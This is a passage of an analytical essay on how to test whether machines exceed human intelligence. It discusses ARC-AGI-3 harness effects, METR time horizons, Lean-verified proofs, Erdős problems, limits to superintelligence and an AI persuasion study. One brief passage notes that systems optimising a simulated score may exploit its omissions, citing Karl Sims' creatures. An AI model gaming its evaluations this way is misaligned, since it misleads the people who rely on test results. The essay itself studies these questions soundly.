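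Unlike the students, though, Ayumu had practised tasks like this for years. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people matched his accuracy after enough practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result with students the following year. Ayumu's accuracy is therefore within human ability, although a young chimpanzee may still learn the task more easily than most people, which would matter under Chollet's definition.

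Goldfeder and colleagues say that many animals echolocate and that humans cannot do it at a high level. But some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes, and the best can judge an object's distance, size and rough shape. In 2021 Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues reported on a ten-week course in echolocation for 12 blind and 14 sighted people. Both groups improved considerably, and some of the sighted people did about as well as blind experts on some of the tests.

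Bats are still far better than people at echolocation, partly because of their bodies. Sound waves reflect poorly from objects much smaller than their wavelength. A tongue click at 3,000 vibrations a second has a wavelength of about 11 centimetres, while a bat's call at 60,000 has one of about 6 millimetres, short enough to detect a moth. People can't make or hear such calls, however clever they are, so this part of the bat's advantage is weak evidence about intelligence.

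In the chimpanzee and echolocation studies, people seemed much less capable before they were trained. No one is known to have trained a person to predict protein structures by showing them thousands of short sequences with their structures, correcting their mistakes immediately and then testing them on unfamiliar sequences. A trained person probably wouldn't come close to AlphaFold, because human working memory is limited, but they might do better than anyone now assumes.

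## Testing machines on tasks no person can do

If someone trained people to predict protein structures, researchers could compare AlphaFold's score with a human one, as they usually want to do. In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and most tests of machine intelligence since then have compared programs with people.

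In mathematics, researchers no longer have people to compare AI models with. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's researchers were delighted about five years ago when a model scored 55 per cent on simple word problems, because children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60. In 2023 the company's best model did very well on those problems and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. By October 2026 OpenAI was publishing proofs of problems that it said nobody had solved.

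### Human abilities as a scale

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that has at least the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points, and a system with 100 points counts as AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

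| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proves a famous conjecture can't score higher. AlphaFold would get about zero because it can't read the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. They wanted to measure human-level AI, so they left out anything that only a specialist, or all specialists together, could do.

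Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories still gets nine points for speed, but he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for stating exactly which people it refers to, but notes that it leaves unclear whether a system that acts only when prompted qualifies.

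In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating AI systems against human performance. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The scale has separate ratings for narrow and general systems. They rate AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, because it does one task, predicting protein structures, better than the world's top scientists. Calculator software is at level 0, "No AI". A general system that is superhuman would be a superintelligence, and they suggest that it might also do things people cannot do at all, such as communicate with animals.

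Percentiles of people stop at 100, so the scale cannot distinguish one superhuman system from a much better one. A system's ranking also depends on whether the top scientists may use software. By 2002 the automatic servers in CASP were almost certainly better than any unaided person at building a new structure, but they lost to experts with computers.

### Puzzles that people can solve

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the player gets small turn-based games with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation first tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed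 it. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that each person can, and the baseline for a level leaves out players who gave up on it.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and automatically condensed long histories. These are three of the six settings for how much the model reasons:

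| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so much of the apparent jump came from comparing two different tests. OpenAI had already complained about that harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that Sol did far better if it could keep its reasoning.

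OpenAI has a point, because the human players kept their memories between moves. But ARC Prize thinks an AGI should manage with its own notes, and only the Standard harness tests all companies' models under the same conditions. Either way, the test has little room left to measure further improvement. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Counting actions can therefore show that a machine is better than people at a game both can play. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

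### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a research organisation in California, measures how long a task a model can do. It records how long skilled people take over a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt them. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds this by fitting a curve, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

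Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of four hours and k = 1, the chance of success is 80 per cent on a one-hour task, 50 per cent on a four-hour task and 20 per cent on a 16-hour task.

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned on the same page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The curve shows why. If the longest tasks in a test take people 8 hours and k = 1, a model with a horizon of 100 hours would succeed at about 93 per cent of them, and one with a horizon of 200 hours at about 96 per cent. A few dozen tasks would be too few to tell the two models apart. Longer tasks would help, but testers would have to pay skilled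 people to spend weeks on each one.

The people whose work METR times may use computers, so the hours it records don't measure unaided ability. For a task that no person has completed, there is no human time to record. Counting the time the machine's own calculation would take by hand would give AlphaFold 2 a time horizon of some 570 million years, a figure that mainly measures the number of multiplications.

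### For and against a human yardstick

Chollet defended the comparison with people in the 2019 paper that introduced ARC. People are the one example of broad intelligence that anyone can study, and a score such as "better than the median person at learning a new game" is easier to understand than "0.3 on a scale covering all computable environments." Trials with people also help test writers check their puzzles. If some of 500 volunteers solve a puzzle, it has a solution and its rules can be discovered.

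Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a scale based on human abilities will miss any ability humans lack, and that imitating people is "far too limited a goal" for AI. This objection is decisive for the argument about proteins, because a test made only of things people can do would give the same result whether human abilities were a small part of possible intelligence or most of it.

Both sides can be right, because they want to measure different things. An employer who wants to know whether a system can replace an accountant needs to compare it with people. Someone who wants to know how far machines surpass people needs tasks that people fail at and a way to mark the answers.

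### Checking answers that people could not find

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding those two numbers, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand in an afternoon.

Researchers check predicted protein structures against experiments, as in CASP. This works only where a laboratory can measure the answer and the measurement doesn't depend on the prediction. The second condition has become harder to meet. Crystallographers now often use an AlphaFold model as the starting point for molecular replacement, which can bias a careless researcher's measured structure towards the predicted one. Researchers can detect this error with good data but may miss it with low-resolution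 data.

Some predictions can be checked by waiting to see what happens. Weather forecasters have always worked this way, and they often use the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the predicted probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, while always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. A forecaster can get a good score by choosing easy questions, such as whether it will rain in the Sahara tomorrow, so everyone must answer the same questions, each with exact wording and a date.

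Developers can test a model's predictions against past events instead of waiting for new ones. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model had beaten the leading conventional weather system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, using weather from years excluded from the training data. This method is fairly reliable for a model trained only on weather records, but a language model's training data may include news from the period it is being asked to predict.

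Simulation is quicker still, and for a game like chess it is exact, because the rules define the whole game. Two programs can play each other, and a gap of 100 rating points means that the stronger one should score about 64 per cent, whether the ratings are 1500 and 1600 or 3500 and 3600, so the scale still works above the level of the best human. Outside games, a simulation leaves things out, and a system that searches hard for a high score may exploit those omissions. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that were supposed to move quickly, and some of them grew tall and fell over instead. Tests of medical AI have a milder version of this problem. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies in which AI matched or beat doctors, but notes that most used invented or neatly written cases, which don't establish that a system is safe or effective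 with real patients.

Mathematicians have the strictest check. They can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects it. Nobody has to trust the author or even understand the proof. But SiliconANGLE (2026) stresses that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone writes "greater than" where the problem has "at least", the kernel may accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

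The accompanying explanation can also be wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the paper and the Lean proof did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. No machine had checked the argument in the paper, which is the one a reader would study to learn why the theorem is true.

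Human referees can judge things that Lean can't, such as whether a solution's citations are adequate. In October 2026 thirty experts graded anonymous solutions to ten research problems for First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on questions mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The best of the five systems, which used GPT-6 Astra as its base model, got nine right. Astra by itself got seven, but the referees found its citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. The grading took two days, and this kind of test works only as long as the referees can follow the proofs.

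### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

The unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are a practical example of a test beyond human ability. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that listed 1,217 Erdős problems in August 2026, of which 652 were unsolved. AI companies had begun to announce solutions by then. In an early announcement in October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found published solutions that Bloom had not known about.

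*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats the complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made about such announcements in a lecture that year. Companies report successes and not failures, they rarely give the cost or the number of attempts, and outsiders can't tell how much human experts helped or how much of the solution was already in the literature. To avoid these problems, Bloom picked 68 conjectures in advance that he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access, within $300 and 72 hours. An independent checker confirmed that the model had proved exactly the given statement without adding an assumption.

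Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. This made the budget larger in practice than Adamczewski and Bloom intended, and they excluded a third solution because it had actually cost $405.

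The third solution concerns sets of whole numbers in which every way of choosing some of the numbers gives a different total. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 have this property, but the second set has a smaller largest number. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of n numbers. Starting at 1 and doubling each time gives a largest number of 2^n / 2, and the best earlier construction reduced this to about 0.22 × 2^n. In 1931, when he was 18, Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that there is no such fraction. If n is large enough, the largest number can be a thousandth of 2^n, or a millionth.

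Epoch AI also ran Astra many more times with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. A single attempt per problem is therefore a noisy measure, and the official score of 3 per cent could easily have been a little higher or lower.

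The test uses only problems that no one had solved, so people automatically score zero, as they did on the questions in Anthropic's biology test that no expert had solved. Astra's score of 3 per cent therefore doesn't show that it is a better mathematician than people, who solved most of the 565 Erdős problems that were already off the list. The other four models' scores of zero are even less informative, because almost any mathematician would presumably also solve none of the 68 problems in 72 hours each. The test can't show whether those models are slightly or vastly worse than Astra.

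The scores may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on an earlier theorem that nobody had yet translated. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the test doesn't cover finding problems to solve, which many mathematicians think is harder than solving them.

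Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems on the list had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release from OpenAI that month. For that release, OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, which it says solved at least 372, or roughly 9 per cent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solutions came with machine-checkable proofs and that OpenAI did not say which problems the model had failed to solve. Three of the 722 manuscripts were soon withdrawn, and thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that none of the three had a Lean proof.

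### A test that uses randomness

All these tests still start from questions that people thought worth asking. Hector Zenil of King's College London wanted a test that didn't depend on human interests. He told Nautilus in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that a test like ARC requires a system to behave like a person, "which doesn't necessarily mean it's intelligent". He defines superintelligence as a flawless ability to find the key features of data and predict whatever is predictable.

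Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, a paper from Zenil's group, turn this into a test that relies, like Legg and Hutter's formula, on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program). They gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each. For the sequence 010101010101, a good answer is "write 01 six times". A poorer one lists the positions of the ones, and the poorest correct answer copies out the sequence. The score is:

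φ = δ1 × ρ1 + (δ2 × ρ2)/10 + (δ3 × ρ3)/100

The three values of ρ are the shares of answers that are real formulas, lists of positions and copies. Each δ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the answers of that type compress the sequences. ChatGPT-4.5 listed positions every time, with a δ of 0.419, so it scored 0.419/10, or about 0.042.

| System | Typical answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own method | Real formulas | 1.000 |
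| ChatGPT-4.5 | Lists of positions | 0.042 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | Copies | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude-4.5 | Wrong | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from superintelligence, that newer models are often worse than older ones, and that real progress will need methods like theirs, which search for short programs.

The table supports this only weakly. The scoring uses complexity estimates from the group's own method, which the paper says excels "by design", so that method's perfect score isn't a test result like the others. It is also odd that the test gives almost no credit for copying out a sequence. Most sequences of zeros and ones, like most Boolean functions, have no pattern, so copying them out is the right answer. With sequences this short, the length of the best program also depends heavily on the programming language, the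 same difficulty that Leike and Hutter found in universal intelligence.

The scoring or the instructions may explain the apparent decline. A model that copies scores 0.008, while one that tries to find a real formula and gets one digit wrong scores zero. ChatGPT-5.2 can surely copy a short sequence, so its zero may mean that it attempted something harder, or that the instructions suited it badly. The models did better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but the group left those out of the main score because it thought the models had probably memorised them. That may be true, but mathematicians also often start by recognising a known sequence.

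Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at their test and still lack common sense. Zenil himself told Nautilus that people who expect general intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data now look "more right than I believed at the beginning".

### When nobody can check

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, and that they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Outsiders can't check the proof until then, but someone can eventually read it or translate it into Lean.

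We may never be able to check a machine's answers to some other questions. Nobody can read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, and most of the surviving texts are very short, so two machines might propose different translations that each fit every tablet. If a government adopts a policy that a program recommends to prevent a war in fifty years' time, nobody will see what would have happened without it.

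One substitute is to test the system on similar questions with known answers. A decipherment program could try Linear B, a related script that Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952. But a language model has been trained on text about Ventris's work, and success on the known script would not guarantee success on the unknown one. AlphaFold's confidence scores, for example, are good on ordinary proteins but often misleading on proteins that switch between two shapes.

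Another method is to look for contradictions. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tried this on systems whose answers are hard to check. A superhuman chess program sometimes gave opposite evaluations of two positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. In each case the researchers could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing the right one.

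Consistency checks reveal errors only when a system's answers contradict each other. A program that interpreted every Linear A tablet as a tax record could be consistent but wrong about all of them, and revealing the mistake might require a newly excavated tablet that repeats a Linear A text in a known language.

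## Whether these tasks show that machines can go far beyond us

Even a perfect check would only show how well a machine does at the tasks someone has checked. Step 5, the claim that machines can go far beyond us, is about tasks in general, and people draw two very different conclusions from it.

The weak conclusion is that some abilities above the human level exist. AlphaFold establishes this for anyone who accepts steps 2 and 3, and chess programs had arguably established it by 1997. The strong conclusion is that a machine could far exceed people at most mental tasks, including ones nobody designed it to do. The weak conclusion doesn't imply the strong one. A crane, for example, can lift more than any weightlifter but can't thread a needle or learn to swim.

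To reach the strong conclusion, the argument needs at least three extra premises:

- Many important tasks have a lot of room above the human level.
- One system can be very good at many tasks, or learn new ones quickly, without losing much at each.
- That system can get the data and experimental results it needs in a reasonable time.

AlphaFold is a single example of room above the human level. It can't learn a second task, and laboratories had already collected its data.

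### What physics allows

Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence gave AlphaFold such a low score, calls the program "very, very narrow" and doesn't use it to argue for a high ceiling. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast, he compares the brain with a large data centre:

| | Human brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
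| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signals per second on one channel | 100 to 200 | 10 billion | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

He says human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit, and he expects machines to surpass people in reasoning as they have in lifting and flying.

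His ratios measure a machine's resources, and ability may grow much more slowly than resources do. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* points out that a cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. Chess programmers have a rule of thumb that doubling a program's computing power adds about 50 rating points, and fewer as play gets closer to perfect. A ten-million-fold increase is about 23 doublings, so it would add at most about 1,150 points. That is roughly the gap between a club player and Magnus Carlsen, which is enormous but not a ten-million-fold difference in skill.

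Distance also reduces the advantage of faster signals. A signal crosses a brain 15 centimetres long in about 5 milliseconds, half the time between two pulses at 100 a second. Light in a glass fibre crosses a 500-metre data centre in 2.5 microseconds, which is 2,000 times quicker, but a channel at Legg's 10 billion signals a second could send 25,000 signals in that time. A data centre therefore can't behave like one enormous, fast brain, because its parts have to do a lot of work separately between messages.

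Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that the brain's limits apply to everything that thinks. Many of those limits come from the material the brain is made of. According to Scientific American, doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40 per cent faster. Thinner axons save energy, but at about 150 to 200 nanometres they become so noisy that they fire by accident, and the thinnest ones in the brain probably already do about six times a second. Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist who worked on these calculations, expects diminishing returns from larger brains but doubts there is a hard limit.

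Computers have physical limits too, but today's machines are far from reaching them. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. On the brain's 20 watts, a computer working at this limit could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain was 10^17 operations a second. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, the computer could do 70 times that many operations on the same power. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, and today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. In 2000 Seth Lloyd put the ultimate limit for a kilogram of matter at about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but reaching it would mean turning the whole kilogram into energy.

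### The argument from evolution

Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Plenty of Room Above Us* that human-level intelligence is not a natural plateau. He thinks evolution left people at that level partly because neurons fire slowly and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. A machine could send signals about four million times faster, fill a building and change its own workings. It could also carry out long chains of steps quickly, whereas a brain can fit only about 100 successive steps into half a second because a neuron needs roughly 5 milliseconds for each.

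Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large, and evolution made most of that difference within a few million years, apparently without meeting any obstacle. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the maximum possible intelligence lay just above the point evolution happened to reach. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people probably have close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a technological civilisation, because they started one soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became clever enough to do so.

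There is some evidence that neurons, at least, have little room left for improvement. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use very similar basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, and Scientific American suggests this may mean that the design has matured. But engineers don't have to build with neurons and, unlike evolution, they don't need every intermediate version to survive and reproduce.

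The evolutionary argument makes it unlikely that human intelligence is exactly at the maximum, but it doesn't show how far above us the maximum is. Similarly, a driver who runs out of petrol at a random point on an unfamiliar road probably hasn't reached the end, but the end could be one mile away or a thousand.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a machine could be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, in roughly the way that people think better than other animals.

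The evidence from biology best fits greater speed and collective intelligence. A clerk with enough paper and time could work out AlphaFold's answer by hand, so most of its visible advantage is speed and memory. The hundreds of agents that Anthropic set to search viral genes were a small step towards a collective. Neither case is a clear example of better thinking. AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre may be one, though the grandmaster who saw it could then explain it.

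Bostrom relies on a comparison with animals to argue that a mind could be better than ours in quality. Modest changes to an ape's brain gave people language and mathematics, so further changes might give a mind abilities that people can't list because they lack them. This argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy. He also thinks that a system with any one of the three advantages could use it to develop the others, so which one it starts with may matter less in the long run.

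### Limits set by the world

Thinking faster helps least when the thinker has to wait for results. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) that AI has advanced most in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers. A cancer researcher, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a treatment works.

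Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that he also mentions, shows how much this matters. If a share p of a project's time is thinking, and the thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-year drug project consists of three years of thinking and seven of trials. If thinking becomes a million times faster, the formula with p = 0.3 gives an overall speedup of about 1.43, so the project still takes about seven years.

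Mukunda's historical example is the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 per cent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. But cost is a poor measure of importance, and Mukunda reports that Robert Oppenheimer told Congress there would have been no bomb without the scientists either.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is much more optimistic but starts from the same idea. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence achieves when other things are scarce. He says these returns can be limited by slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, human laws and habits, and physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He expects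 very capable machines to get around some of these limits, such as by designing better experiments. He imagines millions of copies of a system, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and predicts they would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up.

Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, its surroundings and the culture it learns from, so a much better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve proportionately more. In his view, most of what people call human intelligence is stored outside any brain, in books, tools and institutions. He added that science uses far more people and money than it did a century ago but seems to advance at about the same pace, because each discovery makes the next one harder.

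Yudkowsky published a reply the same year. Surroundings alone can't explain much of the difference between species, which is a difficulty for Chollet. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and after years of teaching she could say about four words. This was partly because of her throat and mouth, but she also never learned to do most of what a human child would have learned in the same house. Culture is only useful to a brain that can learn from it, and a different kind of brain might learn more than ours from the same culture.

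Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists then both at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that superintelligence as people usually conceive it is an incoherent idea. Tools let modern people do vastly more than distant ancestors who had much the same brains, so by those ancestors' standard modern people are already superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as another such tool. On that view, the right comparison is between AI and people who have AI, rather than between AI and an unaided brain. This weakens the striking contrast in the protein argument, but only while the person contributes something, and Elofsson added nothing significant to AlphaFold 3's predictions by inspecting them.

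AlphaFold's history supports both sides of the question. It depended on decades of laboratory measurements. A cleverer program in 1975 would have had only a few dozen structures to learn from, and more thought could not have supplied the rest. But by 2020 everyone in CASP had the same public archive, and AlphaFold used it to make far better predictions, even for proteins without a usable template. Data limited what anyone could achieve, but people and their earlier programs were still far from that limit.

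### Task limits

How far machines can surpass people at a task depends on its task limit, the best performance that any system could reach. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that there can be little room for improvement when a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nothing can do it well.

| Task | The best people | Room above them |
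|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Already play perfectly | None against a careful opponent |
| Chess | Well below the best programs | A lot |
| Predicting the shape of an ordinary protein domain | Far below AlphaFold when unaided | A lot, and programs have used most of it |
| Predicting the weather on a particular day next month | Little better than the average for the season | Very little |

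In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so even the most intelligent machine imaginable could only draw against a careful child. Chess must have a limit too, but top players are well short of it. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put the human back ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that the best programs can now overcome a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, and that figure is still rising slowly.

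With proteins, part of the limit comes from errors in the measurements. If a predictor's errors and the laboratory's errors are independent, they combine like this:

observed error = √(prediction error² + measurement error²)

Suppose the measured positions are typically off by 0.5 ångströms and the predicted ones by 0.3. The observed error is then 0.58. A perfect predictor would still appear to be off by 0.5, so further improvement would barely change the test result.

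The weather is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson say that detailed forecasts become useless after about 10 days. In a simple chaotic system where errors double every day, measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 10 days, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow even faster. More intelligence helps a forecaster use the measurements but can't replace missing ones. Heninger and Johnson add that a superintelligence might still find patterns in chaos that people have missed.

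Researchers can easily mistake a temporary limit for a permanent one. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that better data or methods reduce some of the error that researchers call irreducible. For example, a biologist in 2016 could have concluded from decades of poor results for proteins without templates that prediction had reached its limit.

A limit on one task is also not a limit on machine intelligence as a whole. Even a brilliant mathematician can only draw at noughts and crosses against a careful opponent. But if most of the tasks people care about had low limits, a far more intelligent machine would have little chance to use its advantage. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor believe. They think there are few real-world tasks like chess, where human weaknesses let machines far outperform people. They expected people to be near the limit already at forecasting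 political events such as elections, and at persuading others to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI would do no meaningfully better at either task than trained people, especially those working in teams with simple tools.

### Persuasion

The largest test of persuasion so far went against the reasoning behind that prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text, for a median of 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person. The researchers didn't tell them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

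| Human persuaders | Points by which people shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI's average result.

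In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed rather than quality, to use Bostrom's distinction. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited version also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, which doesn't suggest any special insight into people.

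The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, up to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on opinions, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about persuasion and forecasting are already false or soon will be. The claim about persuasion is slightly overstated. Getting someone to act against their own interests is different from changing their mind about a policy or getting them to give 21 pence to charity. A reader of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argued in a comment that people with goals of their own notice attempts to thwart them and adapt. The participants in these experiments had little at stake, so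 they had little reason to resist. The human persuaders also had to type everything during the conversation, because the software blocked pasting, so they were not the well-equipped teams that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

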